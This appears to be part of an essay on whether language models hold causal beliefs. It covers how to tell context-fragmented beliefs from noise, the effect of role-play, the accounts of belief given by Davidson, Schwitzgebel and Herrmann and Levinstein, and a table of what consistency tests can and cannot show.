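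New information may also reach some fragments and not others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it used the law in one task but rejected it in another. A person who did the same would be a clear example of fragmentation.

Fragmentation isn't always a defect. Egan argues that someone who forms some beliefs unreliably may do better to keep them separate, so that errors in them don't spread to the rest. A language model trained on both medical journals and Reddit might well give better medical answers if it kept what it learned from each separate than if it tried to reconcile the two.

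### Telling fragments from noise

A model whose beliefs are fragmented by context can have the same contradiction rate as one that answers at random. Suppose a model says in half of its conversations that exercise affects the risk of diabetes and denies it in the other half. If it says yes whenever the conversation is about public health and no whenever it is about dieting, two answers from the same kind of conversation always agree and two from different kinds always conflict. If it answers at random, half of the pairs conflict whether or not the conversations are of the same kind.

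A second question provides another check. Suppose the model also answers yes half the time when asked whether exercise affects blood sugar. If the two answers vary independently, each of the four combinations will turn up in a quarter of conversations. If the model has two maps, one with both effects and one with neither, the answers will always match. The researcher should ask the two questions in separate copies of the same conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

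*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* used copies in this way, though not for causal graphs, in the test where two models reasoned about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the probabilities they gave for a case came from differences in the reasoning they had written beforehand.

The disagreement was therefore partly systematic, but that isn't enough to show fragmentation. If a model stored separate fragments of a causal map, the same few sets of answers should recur across many conversations. A model that reasons afresh may reach a new opinion each time.

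Egan also warns that fragments can become too easy to find. If a researcher can assume a separate fragment for every question, any answers will fit, and the fragments explain nothing. One safeguard is to identify the fragments using half of the questions, then use them to predict the answers to the rest. If two or three kinds of context predict those answers well, the model's beliefs are fragmented. If no grouping of contexts predicts them better than the model's overall rate of yes answers does, the answers look like noise.

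Existing studies of causal claims can't settle this. In the climate study by Allein and colleagues, for example, each model answered each question only once, so we can't tell whether differences between its answers to active and passive wording are stable or random.

A third possibility is that the model has a single belief but expresses it differently in different settings. Smolin and Wilder suggest this for the weaker models, which responded differently to bets than to equivalent decisions. The strongest models showed little of this difference. Predictions fitted to their answers in two subject areas also worked well in a third, so these models looked neither fragmented nor noisy in those tasks.

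### Whether there is one believer

Contradictions matter less when a model makes the claims as different characters. A model playing a doctor in 1840 may say that bad air causes cholera, then say in its usual voice that bacteria do. An actor who did the same wouldn't be inconsistent. Researchers should therefore not pool claims that a model makes in different roles, or count claims that it only reports from a source.

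It isn't always obvious when a model is playing a role. In a comment on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a forum post about probes, a reader points out that it is hard to find beliefs in a system capable of "wearing many masks". An internal feature that seems to track the truth might do so only with a certain style of prompt.

The believer could be the model as a whole, a character it plays, or a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder treat this as an experimental question. Egan raises the corresponding question of how fragmented a person can be before there is more than one subject, but doesn't try to answer it.

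Testing each character separately would avoid false contradictions, but a good result would be hard to interpret. If all the 1840 doctor's claims fit together, the model is good at portraying a coherent doctor, but it may not believe in bad air. The same doubt applies to the model's usual voice, unless something distinguishes that voice from a character's. The best evidence of a difference would be that the causal claims the model makes in its usual voice also guide what it does when nobody has given it a role.

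### What different accounts of belief require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have that attitude, and so about how much consistency matters.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that whether something has beliefs depends on how others can interpret its behaviour. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if others can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them, so its beliefs must generally cohere. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Davidson held that isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with one another wouldn't be beliefs at all. But the coherence can be imperfect, and an interpreter should first look for a reading on which the speaker makes sense. For the three answers about exercise, the interpreter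 should ask whether "no effect" meant no direct effect before deciding that the model has contradicted itself.

Eric Schwitzgebel identifies beliefs with dispositions. He set out this account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) and applies it to AI in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. To believe that exercise prevents diabetes is to be disposed to say so, to act accordingly, to draw the obvious conclusions and to feel surprised by contrary evidence. Because language models may feel nothing, Schwitzgebel defines "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk, which leaves out conscious experience. A model believes* a claim if it does the following:

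- It consistently affirms the claim when asked directly.
- It often says things that fit the claim when the claim is relevant.
- It rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance.
- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs*.
- It keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence.

These conditions require each claim to be consistent with closely related claims, not with the whole graph. A model that believes* that exercise lowers weight and that weight raises the risk of diabetes should usually conclude that exercise affects the risk of diabetes. A cycle among distant variables in a 186-variable graph would have little bearing on either belief*. The account therefore doesn't require global consistency, though it is helpful evidence.

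In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models generally didn't meet the conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron, then worked out in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may do better, but a sharp boundary is unlikely, and Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing belief* wherever that is good enough for the purpose.

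Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in it. They propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, all of which come in degrees. Applied to causal claims, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mark settled claims correctly, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Disputed claims, for instance about the minimum wage, are no use for this test.
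- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and also work for combinations of claims.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for medicine, economics and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when it decides what to output.

A fair degree of coherence is necessary here too, but far from sufficient. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, are just as coherent as truth. A model could therefore give perfectly coherent causal answers by tracking what medical articles usually claim, much as Zečević and colleagues suspect models do.

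Accuracy alone can also mislead. An earlier probe seemed to detect true statements with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but this fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. The internal direction that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that such methods are too fragile unless grounded in behaviour. The two approaches are easy to combine for causal claims, because the standard of use already requires a researcher to change the representation and see which answers change.

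On the fragmented view, consistency matters within each map but not between maps. None of these accounts treats perfect global consistency as necessary or sufficient. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs to language models, though further evidence can override it. The paper urges more caution about consciousness. Ascribing beliefs by default seems sensible for causal claims, because consistency tests can supply the further evidence.

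### What each result supports

The conclusions below assume that the questions specified total or direct effects, the population and the period.

| Test outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer to reworded questions | It reliably makes this claim | Whether the claim is true or fits its other claims |
| Its claims fit one causal model much better than random graphs with as many arrows | The claims could describe a single system | Whether they are true, and whether the model combined them or repeated consistent text |
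| Its claims fit, but the graph is nearly full or nearly empty | Very little | Whether a less extreme set of claims would fit |
| Its claims fit after a program repairs them | The repaired graph may be usable | Whether the model's own claims fit |
| Its effect sizes get a positive score from Jahn and Janzing | They aren't obviously implausible | Whether they are right |
| Its effect sizes get a negative score | Some of them are probably wrong | Which ones |
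| Its claims conflict, and exact cancellation is implausible | At least one claim is false | Which one, and whether the model has beliefs |
| A few kinds of context predict which of two conflicting claims it makes | Its beliefs are fragmented, or it is playing different characters | Which of these it is, and which claims are true |
| No context predicts which claim it makes | It has no settled belief on that question | Whether it has beliefs on other questions |
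| Changing one claim changes its consequences and little else | The claim works like a belief, and the model has some understanding of what follows from it | Whether the claim is true, and whether the model is conscious |
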